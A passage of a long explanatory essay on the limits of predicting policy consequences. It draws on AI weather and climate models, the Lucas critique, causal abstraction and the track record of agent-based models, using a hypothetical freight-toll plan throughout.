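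Google's latest system, described in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), is better still. Over six weeks in July and August 2026, its upper-atmosphere scores for the first week of the forecast were about 10% better than those of the second version of AIFS ENS. Over all of 2024, it beat its predecessor, which is little more than a year older, by about 5%. That is like getting an equally accurate forecast six hours earlier, and it is roughly twice the traditional rate of improvement of about one day per decade. Its rain forecasts were also more reliable than those of earlier global models, which were overconfident.

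However, Rasp and colleagues measured its skill only for rain of up to four millimeters in six hours. Heavier rain is too rare for its forecasts to be scored reliably, even with a year of global forecasts. Yet people most need forecasts of heavy rain. In April 2025 a storm dropped as much as 446 millimeters in a day on parts of the southern Alps. ECMWF's two ensembles gave early indications of an extreme event, but both underpredicted the peak, the AI ensemble by more.

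### Climate decades ahead

London will be warmer in July 2050 than in January 2050, even though nobody can forecast its weather on 1 July 2050. The Earth's tilt determines how much sunlight London gets in each season, and chaos in the atmosphere doesn't change that. Climate projections rely on the same kind of reasoning. They work out how the average weather changes when the flow of energy changes, without predicting the order of individual storms.

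A one-line calculation gives a rough estimate of how much doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet on average. The doubling traps about four extra watts per square meter, and each degree of warming makes the Earth send about 1.3 more watts per square meter back into space. The two balance after about 4/1.3 ≈ 3 °C of warming, once the oceans have caught up. Weather moves heat around, but it shifts the global average for a single year by only a few tenths of a degree.

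Forecasting doesn't always get harder as the horizon gets longer. ECMWF says its forecasts of European rainfall four to six months ahead are not reliable at all. At that range, the starting state no longer helps much, and the slow change in the energy balance doesn't yet stand out.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten matched it within the uncertainties. Several date from the 1970s, when the planet had not warmed for about three decades, so they did not succeed by extending a trend.

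Some of the others were wrong because their authors misjudged how much of each gas people would emit. James Hansen's main projection from 1988 overestimated warming by about 50%. It assumed that emissions of methane and of gases that damage the ozone layer would keep growing quickly, but countries soon agreed to phase out the ozone-damaging gases. When Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of trapped energy instead, 14 of the 17 projections were right. A planner could similarly report how traffic depends on fuel prices along with its forecast, so that the summary would still be useful to the official if the guess about fuel prices was wrong.

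Regional trends are much harder to project. Clara Deser and colleagues at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research studied 30 runs of a single climate model with identical greenhouse gases. The runs differed only in their starting air temperatures in 1920, by less than a trillionth of a degree. On average across the runs, North American winters warmed between 1963 and 2012. But in some runs most of the continent warmed strongly, while in others large areas got colder. Even a perfect model would give only a range for one region, and somebody planning for that region would need to see the range as well as the average.

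Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's main climate modeling institute, wrote in *Nature* in March 2024 that 2023 had been about 0.2 °C warmer than climate scientists expected. That is roughly as much as the planet warms in a decade. Researchers have suggested several causes, including a decline in low clouds and new rules for cleaner ship fuel, which removed some pollution that reflects sunlight.

Chance may also have played a part. Shiv Priyam Raghuraman and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps as large as the one from 2022 to 2023 in simulations with no outside influences. They found them in only 1.6% of years, but in 10.3% of the cases where, as in 2023, a warm El Niño phase in the Pacific followed a long cool phase. So the ensembles can show that such a jump is possible without any new cause, but they can't rule out a new cause in 2023, because a model that gets clouds wrong might produce the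 same jumps for the wrong reasons. One surprising year barely changes the record of the long-term projections, but it is a reason not to assume that an ensemble covers every possible outcome.

### Errors that every run shares

Running a model from fifty different starting states cannot reveal an error that all fifty runs share. During a heatwave in France in late April 2025, ECMWF's physics ensemble predicted temperatures that were too low even one day ahead, while the AI ensemble came closer. A second model, built differently, can expose errors that more runs of the first would not.

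Models that look separate may share errors. Climate researchers often combine models from many institutes, and some of these models are variants of one another. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) warns that including several variants of one model can bias the result. If 40 of 50 freight simulations assume that every haulier will use a cheaper night train, their agreement provides little more evidence than a single simulation would.

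Ensembles also leave out events that nobody put in the model. A volcanic eruption can cool the planet for a year or two, but climate projections can't include the date of the next one. In the freight plan, the equivalent might be a war that diverts the port's main shipping route. The planner should list such events separately, since the ensemble gives them no probability.

Even if the model can produce an event, a set of runs may not include it. An event with a 1% chance of occurring in each run has a 60% chance of being absent from all 50 runs. If no run shows the town losing its hospital road, that is therefore only a weak reason to tell the official that it won't happen. The planner would need thousands of runs to say much about a risk that small.

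### What a one-off plan lacks

Weather forecasters can correct their mistakes because the laws of physics stay the same and the weather doesn't react to the forecast. Neither is true of a region's economy. Even in weather forecasting, learned shortcuts are sensitive to small changes. ECMWF (2026) reports that its AI model got worse when ECMWF improved its estimates of the starting state in 2026. The model had learned from the old estimates and recovered its skill only after retraining on the new ones. A planner that learned from ten years of freight traffic might similarly lose much of its skill when a new tunnel opens, and there would be little new data for retraining.

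Forecasters also score their forecasts every day in thousands of places, while a planner may have only a few plans to score. If a planner gives each of ten plans a 30% chance of failing and three fail, that is weak evidence that the 30% was right. If the true chance were 50%, three or fewer would still fail 17% of the time. The guide to forecast verification notes that a single probability forecast is difficult to check. If the planner gives the hospital road a 30% chance of closing, neither outcome will show that the figure was wrong.

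The planner can still build a track record for part of the plan by committing to predictions for the first six months. Monthly traffic forecasts for each of the 60 tolled roads would give the official 360 predictions to check. Because the roads affect one another, these would amount to fewer than 360 independent tests, and accurate forecasts of ordinary traffic would be weak evidence that the planner can predict rare events.

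Climate researchers face a similar shortage, since they can't wait until 2050 to score a projection. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) sets three tests instead. Models have to match observations since 2015 that their developers held back and reproduce ancient climates such as the last ice age. Models that learned from data also have to predict the future of a different simulated planet from its past. The planner could adapt the first and third tests by forecasting years of traffic it hadn't seen and predicting the outcomes in somebody else's simulation of a region.

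None of these tests fully covers a choice between two futures, because only one will happen. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) examines this problem for epidemics, with one projection for high vaccination and another for low. Two models may be equally accurate about the scenario that happens but differ greatly in how wrong they are about the other.

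## Whether a prediction still holds once the plan changes the system

Hauliers will change their habits in response to the freight plan's tolls, but the planner learned from their old habits. Weather forecasting doesn't have this problem because the weather doesn't react to the forecast.

### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s economists were using large statistical models to compare government policies. A typical model had the form

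*y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).*

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is what the government sets, such as tax rates, and *ε* is random shocks. *θ* is a list of fixed numbers estimated from past data, such as how much of an extra dollar people spend. To evaluate a policy, economists put the planned *x* into the equation and calculated future values of *y* with the same *θ*.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a new policy would change *θ*. The numbers in *θ* reflect decisions by people and firms, who decide partly by what they expect the government to do, and a new policy changes those expectations. A model can therefore forecast the next few months very well and still be useless for comparing policies. Lucas accepted that the models of the time forecast well, but noted that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations, which they would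 hardly need to do if *θ* were fixed.

His best-known example is inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, and the models implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation. Lucas explained the pattern differently. When a firm sees the price of its product rise, it can't tell at first whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are going up. It assumes a bit of both, so it produces somewhat more and hires more people. This gives

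*output above normal = s·b·(inflation − expected inflation),*

where *b* is how strongly firms respond to a better price for their own product, and *s* is the share of a surprising price rise that they think is specific to it.

As an invented example, suppose that *s·b* is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal, and in a year with none it is 1% below. An economist who plots many such years will find a straight line, and will predict that 6% inflation every year would keep output 2% above normal. But if inflation is 6% every year, people come to expect 6%. The bracket is then zero, so output and employment are back to normal even though inflation is three times as high.

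The slope of the line can change too. In Lucas's model, *s* is the variance of individual prices around the general level, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the general level. If the two variances are equal, *s* is one half. If a new policy triples the variance of the general level, *s* falls to a quarter, so even a surprise has only half its former effect.

Inflation and unemployment both rose in the 1970s, which fits Lucas's argument. But Keynesian economists who tested for shifts in people's behavior mostly attributed the rise to other causes. The critique shows that a relationship can break when policy changes, but how far it will break in a particular case has to be determined from evidence.

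A prediction can be badly wrong once the plan changes the system. Lucas also looked at a tax credit for firms that buy new machines. Other economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms would think it permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end soon will hurry to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit typically available for one year and then absent for five would have about 4.5 times the estimated effect on investment while it lasted, and about seven times in an extreme case.

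He thought policy makers could still predict people's responses if they followed a stable rule that everyone understood. By that standard, publishing all 7,200 tolls on the first day is better than announcing them month by month. But hauliers also have to believe the list. If they expect the next regional council to scrap it, they won't move their warehouses. The planner would then have to estimate how many hauliers expect this.

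### One total, two effects

A macro-variable can also mislead when nobody's expectations are involved. Total cholesterol in the blood consists mainly of two kinds, LDL, which contributes to heart disease, and HDL, which is more common in people who don't get it. The philosophers Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use invented numbers to show what happens if a researcher knows only the total:

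| LDL | HDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| Low | High | Medium | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Suppose two drugs each bring everybody's total cholesterol to medium. The risk of heart disease is then 10% with the drug that produces high HDL and low LDL, and 80% with the drug that does the reverse. In the invented population, about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, because high LDL is more common than high HDL. An insurer can use that figure to predict which customers will become ill, but it would mislead a doctor choosing between the drugs, because neither drug produces a 61% risk.

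Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomized trial would correctly measure the effect of the drug it tested, but would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total might have the opposite effect on heart disease. HDL itself may be similarly ambiguous, since drugs that raise it have mostly failed to prevent heart disease in trials.

If both medium rows had a risk of 30%, a doctor could predict the risk of heart disease from total cholesterol alone. The total could still be misleading about another disease that depends only on HDL. So a macro-variable may be enough to predict one outcome but not another. From "a thousand fewer lorries a night", the official can roughly predict the change in emissions, because a lorry pollutes about as much on one road as on another, but not the effect on the hospital, which depends on which road the lorries have left.

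### Acting and then summarizing

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turn this into a formal condition. Suppose we have a detailed model of a system and a simpler model that contains only macro-variables. The simpler model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if

*τ(P^do(i)) = Q^do(ω(i)) for every allowed intervention i.*

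*P^do(i)* is the detailed model's probabilities for the micro-states after intervention *i*, and *τ* converts them into probabilities for the macro-variables. *ω* translates the intervention into the simpler model's terms, and *Q* is that model's probabilities. Acting on the detailed system and then summarizing the result must give the same answer as summarizing the action and then using the simpler model to calculate the result. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition for cellular automata is similar, with the passage of time in place of the intervention.

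Total cholesterol fails the test. In the simple model, both drugs become "set the total to medium", so it gives both the same risk, while the detailed model gives 10% for one and 80% for the other.

Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that averages pass the test in some simple cases. In a freight example, lorries start from three depots and spread over four roads. If every lorry makes two trips a day, 30 more lorries make 60 more trips whichever depots they start from, so the planner can ignore the depots when predicting total traffic. If lorries from one depot make three trips instead, 30 more lorries could make anywhere from 60 to 90 more trips, and the planner can no longer predict total traffic from the number of lorries alone.

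The result depends on which interventions the definition allows. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the example of 99 voters in three groups, where people in the same group respond to two advertisements with the same probabilities. A model that tracks only each group's total vote is exact if the campaign can only run the advertisements. But if someone could change voter 3's vote directly, it isn't clear what that would correspond to in the simpler model. Similarly, a consequence summary might be accurate for the plan as proposed but wrong after the official's first amendment, such as closing a road instead of putting a toll on it.

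Beckers and Halpern think the definition of exact transformation is too loose, because a convenient choice of *ω* can hide important differences between two models. In their stricter versions, *ω* must follow from *τ*. In the strictest version, each macro-variable must also summarize a separate group of details. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) brings several of these definitions into one framework. For a reviewer, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) may be more useful, because it allows the simpler model to be only roughly right.

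All these conditions compare one model with another. Both models can meet them and still be wrong about the region, as a verified simulation can, for example because they leave out hauliers' expectations.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A planner that learned from past traffic may also have to predict the effects of tolls higher than any it has seen. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a controlled test of this kind on FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. They trained it from scratch 25 times, five times on each of five sets of data:

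- all the weather from 1979 to 2015
- the same data without Category 3–5 tropical cyclones, the strongest kinds
- the same data without an equal number of random samples that contained no such storms
- the data without strong storms in the western Pacific
- the data without strong storms in the North Atlantic

Sun and colleagues then used every version to forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The versions trained on all the data, or with random samples missing, did fairly well, though their storms were somewhat too weak. The versions trained without strong tropical cyclones could not forecast them. Their storms stopped strengthening near the most extreme values in their training data. When the researchers started these versions from a storm that was already stronger than that, the models predicted it would weaken.

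These versions were as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones, and they predicted the strong storms' paths about as well. A forecaster who looked at average scores would have had no reason to expect them to forecast a devastating storm as a moderate one.

The versions trained without strong storms from only one ocean did much better, because they could use what they had learned from the other. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their central pressure is equally low, because they get their energy in a different way.

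Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found a similar weakness in newer AI models. Most of these models beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast on average but did worse than it on record heat, cold and wind. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the event exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit in each place.

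Several replies have since appeared, mostly about newer models that produce a range of outcomes, whereas Sun and Zhang tested models that give a single forecast. *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that such models now beat the physics-based ones on record heat. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The best, from Google DeepMind, predicted the positions of about 90% of the 2025 storms better than ECMWF's physics ensemble, but it still underestimated the strongest winds.

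AI models also forecast the extreme rain in Dubai in 2024 up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, gives "translocation" as the likely reason, meaning that the models had trained on similar storms in other regions. This agrees with Sun's result for the two oceans.

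*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) comes closest to a counterexample. Its model was trained without 96 of the most extreme rainstorms on record, including Hurricane Harvey, yet generated many storms beyond the limit of its training data. But the task was easier than Sun's in one respect, because the model had to generate plausible extreme storms on request, while FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become extreme.

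Learned models can therefore sometimes go beyond their data, particularly when they were trained on the same process somewhere else. A planner with no data on a €20 toll in this region might still predict its effects well if its training data included one in a region with similar hauliers and trains. Without such an example, it might predict roughly what happened at the highest toll in its data, and its good record on ordinary months would not reveal this. A Category 5 storm also obeys the same physical laws as a weaker one, but a haulier facing a €20 toll may do something no haulier has done before, such as moving to another port.

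### Staying within known ranges

People who think large-scale outcomes are predictable can accept all this and reply that most plans are less novel than a record storm. Some relationships, such as the limit on how many containers the night trains can carry, don't depend on expectations. Others may hold within the range already tried. Suppose tolls on the valley road have varied between €8 and €14 because successive operators had different debts to repay. Those changes had nothing to do with traffic, so they are almost as good as an experiment, and the planner can use them to predict the effect of a €12 toll.

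For changes beyond that range, the planner can propose proceeding in stages. It might raise the toll on the coast road from €14 to €16 and predict 4% fewer lorries. If lorry traffic falls by 3.8%, the toll goes up to €18. If it falls by only 1%, the relationship no longer holds, and the toll stays at €16 while the planner revises its model. Staging also makes the official's job easier, because a two-page summary only has to describe the next stage accurately and include the result that would stop the plan.

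Each stage has to last long enough to detect the change. If the number of lorries varies randomly by about 5% from week to week, then with 50 weeks of counts before the change and 50 after, the typical error in the difference is 1%. A real drop of 2% would be only just detectable. Counting lorries on several roads would reduce the error if the roads' random variations were unrelated.

Trials can also give the wrong answer, and Lucas's tax credit shows one way. Hauliers won't move a warehouse for a six-month trial, so the trial will miss any effects of such moves on rents and nearby towns. A temporary discount on electric lorries would overstate the effect of a permanent one, because hauliers would hurry to buy lorries they were going to need anyway. It is better to announce that each stage will be permanent unless a stated limit is broken, though hauliers will still wonder whether it will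 last.

A trial on a few roads has a different problem. If six of the 60 roads get higher tolls, lorries can switch to the other 54, so the tolls look very effective. Once all 60 have them, most of those lorries have no cheaper road to switch to, and traffic falls much less than in the trial.

Like the monthly toll rule, staging does little about effects that can't be undone, and it may miss effects that appear late. A good result in year one would not stop a town's last haulage firm from closing in year four. Each stage also leads people to sign leases and buy lorries, which makes it harder for the next council to reverse the plan.

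### What would settle it for the freight plan

The planner could run Sun's experiment on its own data by removing every month in which a toll was above €12, training on the rest, and forecasting the removed months. If its forecasts for €14 look like its forecasts for €12, nobody should rely on its forecast for €20. It could also train only on the years before the region's last major change in tolls and forecast the years after it. This would test for Lucas's problem, since hauliers had to adjust their expectations then too.

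To check for the cholesterol problem, the planner would look for two ways to produce the same value of a macro-variable. For example, it could take 200 lorries a night off the valley road by raising the toll, and on other nights take off the same number by making the trains cheaper. If hospital delays are the same both times, the official can rely on a forecast of lorry numbers alone. If they differ, the summary also has to state how the plan will reduce the traffic.

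Past data may not include any high tolls, and the council may be unwilling to experiment on the road to a hospital. In that case the planner can't show that its prediction for that road will still hold under the plan, and the official would do better to insist on the barrier.

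## The record of agent-based models in predicting policy effects

If the region has never had a €20 toll, the planner could simulate how every haulier would respond. On Wolfram's view, running the whole process is the only way to learn how an irreducible system will turn out. An *agent-based model* is a simulation of this kind, in which many individual actors follow rules and their interactions produce the overall result. For about 25 years, researchers have used such models to predict the effects of real policies, so we can compare some of the predictions with what happened.

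### How an agent-based model works

Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, define these models by how they move from one step to the next:

*(x₁, …, x_N, y) at time t is drawn from P(earlier values of x and y; a₁, …, a_N; θ).*

The model has a large number *N* of agents. For agent *i*, *x_i* contains the attributes that change, such as a haulier's cash, and *a_i* contains those that don't, such as its home depot. *y* contains system-wide quantities, such as the price of fuel, and *θ* contains the fixed numbers in the rules. *P* gives the probability of each possible next state. Most other economic models solve equations for a state in which supply equals demand, while an agent-based model only calculates each state from earlier ones.

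Suppose 2,000 lorries a day can take either the coast road or the valley road. The coast road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 lorries, and the valley road takes 30 minutes plus one for every 100. Each day, a tenth of the drivers on the slower road switch to the other. If the simulation starts with 1,000 lorries on each road, the coast road takes 30 minutes and the valley road 40, so 100 drivers switch to the coast road the next day. After a week, about 1,500 lorries use the coast road, and both roads take about 35 minutes. The number then keeps fluctuating around 1,500.

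The effect of a toll on the coast road depends on how drivers weigh money against time. If they dislike the toll as much as five extra minutes, the balance moves to 1,250 lorries, so the toll diverts 250. If they dislike it half as much, it diverts 125. Running the simulation doesn't show which is right, so somebody has to find out separately how much drivers dislike the toll.

A model of the real freight network would take more work:

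1. Create the agents, for instance 50,000 lorries with the region's actual mix of depots, loads and contracts. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona remark that this step can need more code than the model itself.
2. Write rules for how the agents choose roads, accept jobs and set prices.
3. Fit the numbers that nobody has measured. Modelers can try many values for how much drivers dislike a toll, run the simulation with each, and keep those that best reproduce past traffic. They have to compare the right quantity, because the total on both roads is 2,000 whatever the toll, so matching it reveals nothing about the drivers.
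4. Run the model many times with different random events, as weather forecasters do with an ensemble, and average the results or count them.

An agent-based model can produce a *forecast*, which is a claim about what will happen, or a *conditional scenario*, which is a claim about what would happen under certain conditions. For example, a scenario might give the traffic level if the council charged drivers €20 and fuel prices stayed the same. If fuel prices double, a wrong traffic figure doesn't refute the scenario. Modelers can rerun the model afterward with the real fuel price, but by then they know the actual traffic figure and may adjust other parts of the model to match it. A summary of a plan's consequences depends on two conditional scenarios, one with the plan and one without.

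Some of the best-known results in the field are about policies that were never tried, so nobody can check them. John Geanakoplos and colleagues (2012) built a model that reproduced the housing market of Washington, D.C. from 1997 to 2009. In the model, higher interest rates did little to prevent the housing bubble, while stricter limits on mortgage size did much more. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona think such conclusions are more trustworthy when the model has reproduced what actually happened. That seems right, but a model can match the past for the wrong reasons, and Lucas's critique applies to any behavioral rule in the model that borrowers would have changed under the stricter limits.

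### One agent for every Austrian

*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) simulates Austria with one agent for each of its 8.8 million people and more than half a million firms. Firms in 62 industries buy from one another in the proportions that official statistics record. Buyers find sellers partly by chance, though large firms and firms with low prices attract more of them. Every agent expects growth and inflation to follow a simple trend, which it re-estimates every quarter. Most of the numbers in the rules come directly from official data, so the researchers did not have to fit them.

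They started the model in each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each start for up to three years, and averaged the runs. They compared the results with four standard methods:

- *AR(1)* predicts a variable's next value from its last value, with one straight-line equation.
- *VAR(1)* does this for eight variables at once, so each can affect the others.
- A *VECM* adds long-run relationships between those variables.
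- A *DSGE model*, the kind many central banks use, assumes that households and firms plan ahead optimally.

These are the typical errors in their forecasts of GDP, the value of everything the economy produces, in percent:

| Model | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| VAR(1) | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| DSGE | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based | 1.33 | 2.97 |
| AR(1) | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| VECM | 0.77 | 2.06 |

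The simulation of a whole country did about as well as a single equation, and none of the differences for GDP were statistically significant. The VECM, which contains no agents, had the smallest errors. The simulation was still progress, because earlier agent-based models could only reproduce general features of an economy, such as how often recessions occur. But Austria's growth ranged only from about zero to 3% a year in this period, so a typical error of 1.3% after one year is not small.

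Poledna and colleagues also gave both models the true future path of exports, imports and public spending. The three-year error fell from 2.97 to 1.26 for the agent-based model and from 2.89 to 1.44 for the single equation. Part of this improvement is automatic, because GDP includes public spending and exports minus imports. Even so, adding these data improved the forecasts far more than simulating eight million people did.

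A detailed model can also forecast each part of the economy, which an equation for total GDP can't do. The results were mixed. The agent-based model's three-year errors were 10% smaller than a VAR(1)'s for construction but almost four times as large for real estate. They were 38% smaller for the group of industries that includes transport, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the researchers used final, revised statistics, and Austria's tables of purchases between industries appear four or five years late.

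### Forecasting the British lockdown

In May 2020 a group based mainly at Oxford predicted that British GDP in the second quarter of the year would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The first official estimate of the fall was 22.1%. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median forecast of other institutions and firms was 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was 30%.

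The Oxford model has 55 industries, each represented by one firm, and one household that does all the consuming. Each day the industries order supplies, produce what they can with the workers and stocks they have, and ration their output if they run short. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, who both worked on it, count it as agent-based because the industries are separate units that react to one another. It isn't agent-based in the stricter sense of simulating many individual people and firms.

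The main innovation in the model by Pichler and colleagues was a better account of what industries need. Many models assume that an industry uses all its supplies in fixed proportions. Steel companies buy some restaurant meals, so in such a model, closing restaurants stops steel production. Pichler and colleagues got information that a faster computer would not have supplied by asking industry analysts which supplies each industry could do without for two months. Their model then ignored shortages of those supplies.

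They later tested whether the accurate total had been luck. Severe shocks combined with fixed proportions made the simulated economy collapse almost completely, while mild shocks combined with flexible production gave too small a recession. Several combinations in between gave about the right total, so the accurate total doesn't show that each assumption was right. Predictions for single industries were typically off by 14 percentage points in the May forecast and 12 in the revised version. Those for vehicle manufacturing and air transport were among the least accurate.

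A close forecast is also more likely to be luck when many groups make forecasts. If 20 groups had published figures spread evenly between 10% and 30%, the closest would have been within about half a point of the truth, regardless of what they knew. The Oxford forecast was 0.6 points off. But the group published it before the official figure came out, so they could not have fitted the model to that figure.

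The version from May, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), also included conditional scenarios for ending the lockdown. In some of them, reopening a single industry reduced total output because supplies were scarce. This would have been very useful to a government if true, but the British government reopened many industries at once, so the prediction was not tested.

### Simulating an epidemic

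CovidSim, from Imperial College London, is agent-based in the strict sense. It places every simulated person in a household and most of them in a school or workplace, and calculates who infects whom. On 16 March 2020, a week before the British lockdown, Neil Ferguson and colleagues published its projection that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die without control measures or changes in people's behavior.

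This was a conditional scenario whose condition did not hold, but critics often treat it as a failed forecast because the UK had recorded only about 41,000 deaths by the end of that summer. Ken Rice and colleagues later reran CovidSim with the measures Britain had adopted. They found that it would have forecast the first wave well if Ferguson's team had assumed that each early case infected about 3.5 other people instead of 2.4.

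Wouter Edeling and colleagues tested how much CovidSim's results depend on its 940 inputs. The results were most sensitive to 19 of them, and the model magnified uncertainty in these by up to 300%. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that three inputs produced half of the variation: how long an infection takes to become contagious, how soon infected people isolate themselves, and how well social distancing works. The last two are about human behavior. The model also did not match later data well even after Edeling and colleagues allowed for uncertain inputs, so its structure or its scenarios must have been wrong too.

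Sweden provides a harder test because it mostly kept the policy that modelers had assumed. In April 2020 Jasmine Gardner and colleagues used an approach based on Imperial's to project deaths under Sweden's fairly mild measures. Their median was 96,000, with a range of 52,000 to 183,000. Sweden had recorded fewer than 6,000 deaths by the end of July.

One likely reason is that many Swedes became cautious without being ordered to. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe a later model that simulated half a million people in the New York area and included this reaction. The model produced similar numbers of deaths and similar economic damage whether the government imposed a lockdown or people stayed at home out of fear.

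The freight plan needs the same care. If the planner's "without the plan" scenario assumes that hauliers will sit in ever longer queues for ten years, the plan will look much better than it is, because some of them would move to the night trains anyway.

### A toll in Stockholm

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers 10 to 20 kronor, roughly €1 to €2, each time they drove into or out of the inner city. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. It rose when the charge stopped after seven months, and fell again when the charge returned a year later. These reversals make the charge's effect much clearer than that of most policies.

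Planners had forecast the effects of congestion pricing with an ordinary transport model, which is not agent-based and uses equations for the share of travelers who choose each destination, kind of transport and route. In *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts*, Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2013) compared the forecasts with the outcome on the planners' four main concerns: traffic at bottlenecks, traffic in the center, use of public transport, and diversion to roads around the city. The forecasts were good enough on all four for planners to draw the right conclusions. They also found that the model did considerably better than experts who relied on their own judgment.

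The model's one major weakness was that it did not simulate queues building up and clearing during the day, so it failed to predict how much time drivers would save. Other researchers later applied two more detailed models that simulate these queues. Both were more realistic and reproduced the overall fall in traffic, but their estimates of how much society gained from the congestion charge differed substantially.

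This is encouraging for an official deciding on the freight plan, since a simple model predicted the main effects of a toll in a city that had never had one. But the Stockholm charge was small and the trial lasted only seven months, so the result is little evidence that a model could predict the effects of a €20 toll, or slower effects such as warehouses moving.

### Smaller price steps on Nasdaq

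In March 2001, the American stock exchange Nasdaq began moving from price steps of a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to steps of one cent. *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes the agent-based model that the company BiosGroup had built to predict the effects.

In the model, dealers and investors trade a single stock whose true value changes at random, and each investor has only a rough idea of that value. Some dealers follow a "parasitic" strategy: they offer a price one step better than the best current one, and so take trades from dealers who worked out what the stock was worth. This is fairly expensive with 6.25-cent steps but costs almost nothing with one-cent steps. The researchers had records of which dealer was behind each trade, and for some simple strategies they could reproduce a dealer's behavior with 60–70% precision.

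The Nasdaq model's builders made six main predictions, including that parasitic strategies would become more effective and that prices would become less informative about what the stock was worth. In *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (2019), Alexander Outkin, who helped build the model, counts five of the six as correct.

That score is probably too generous. Several predictions say only that something "may" happen, which rules out little. One was that investors' average wealth might fall, although the simulated effect was not statistically significant. The numerical prediction was that trading volume would rise by 15% to 600%. According to PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch*, the exchange reported that volume had risen by 1% since the change, which is outside even that wide range.

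The list also leaves out what may have been the most important effect for investors, a fall in the average gap between the best buying and selling prices from 7.8 to 3.8 cents. GAO's *Securities Markets* (2005), a review by the US government's audit office, found that trading costs had fallen significantly for both small and large investors.

The model was better at predicting how dealers would behave. Outkin cites evidence from Nasdaq's study that dealers stepped in ahead of customers' orders more often after the change, as the model had predicted. In Hayek's terms, the model made some correct pattern predictions. But a regulator who read only the six predictions would have expected most of the change's drawbacks and missed its main benefit.

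### Simulated people who answer questions

All of these models rely on rules that somebody has written for how people behave, and many of their errors come from those rules. Researchers have recently tried replacing the rules with language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of text where people explain what they want and why.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each. A language model then read each person's transcript and answered new questions in that person's place. Its answers matched the person's on about 69% of the questions from a large national survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model predicted their answers about 85% as accurately as they did themselves. The model was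 less accurate in economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger.

Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) tested predictions about the effects of interventions, which is closer to what a planner needs. They collected 70 experiments in which researchers showed different messages or questions to different groups of Americans and compared the groups' answers. They used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to simulate the participants. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. For unpublished experiments, which the model could not have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90.

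A correlation can be high even if all the predictions are too large, and GPT-4 tended to overestimate the effects. Overestimating matters less when choosing the most persuasive of several messages than when setting a toll, where the official needs to know whether it will divert 250 lorries or 125. GPT-4 was also worse at predicting the results of experiments on everyday behaviour than those of survey experiments. Much stronger models exist now and may do better on both.

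Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg (2025) reviewed simulations in which many language-model agents interact and found that researchers seldom validated them well. Many studies relied on people's judgment of whether the agents seemed believable, but a simulated haulier might complain about tolls convincingly and still choose a route that real hauliers would not.

In both Park's and Hewitt's tests, each simulated person answers alone, without interacting with the others. But in the freight network, an error in one haulier's choice changes the queues that all the others face. Because the agents all come from the same language model, they may also share errors, as runs of a single weather model do.

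The planner could check for this, for example by interviewing 300 hauliers, simulating each of them, and comparing the simulated choices with what the same hauliers did when the region last changed its tolls. The official would learn more from the result than from a description of the simulation.

### Does more detail help?

If irreducibility were the main obstacle to predicting societies, models that simulate more detail should predict better, and simple equations should fail. Extra detail should help little if the main obstacle is that researchers don't know how people will behave or what will happen outside the system.

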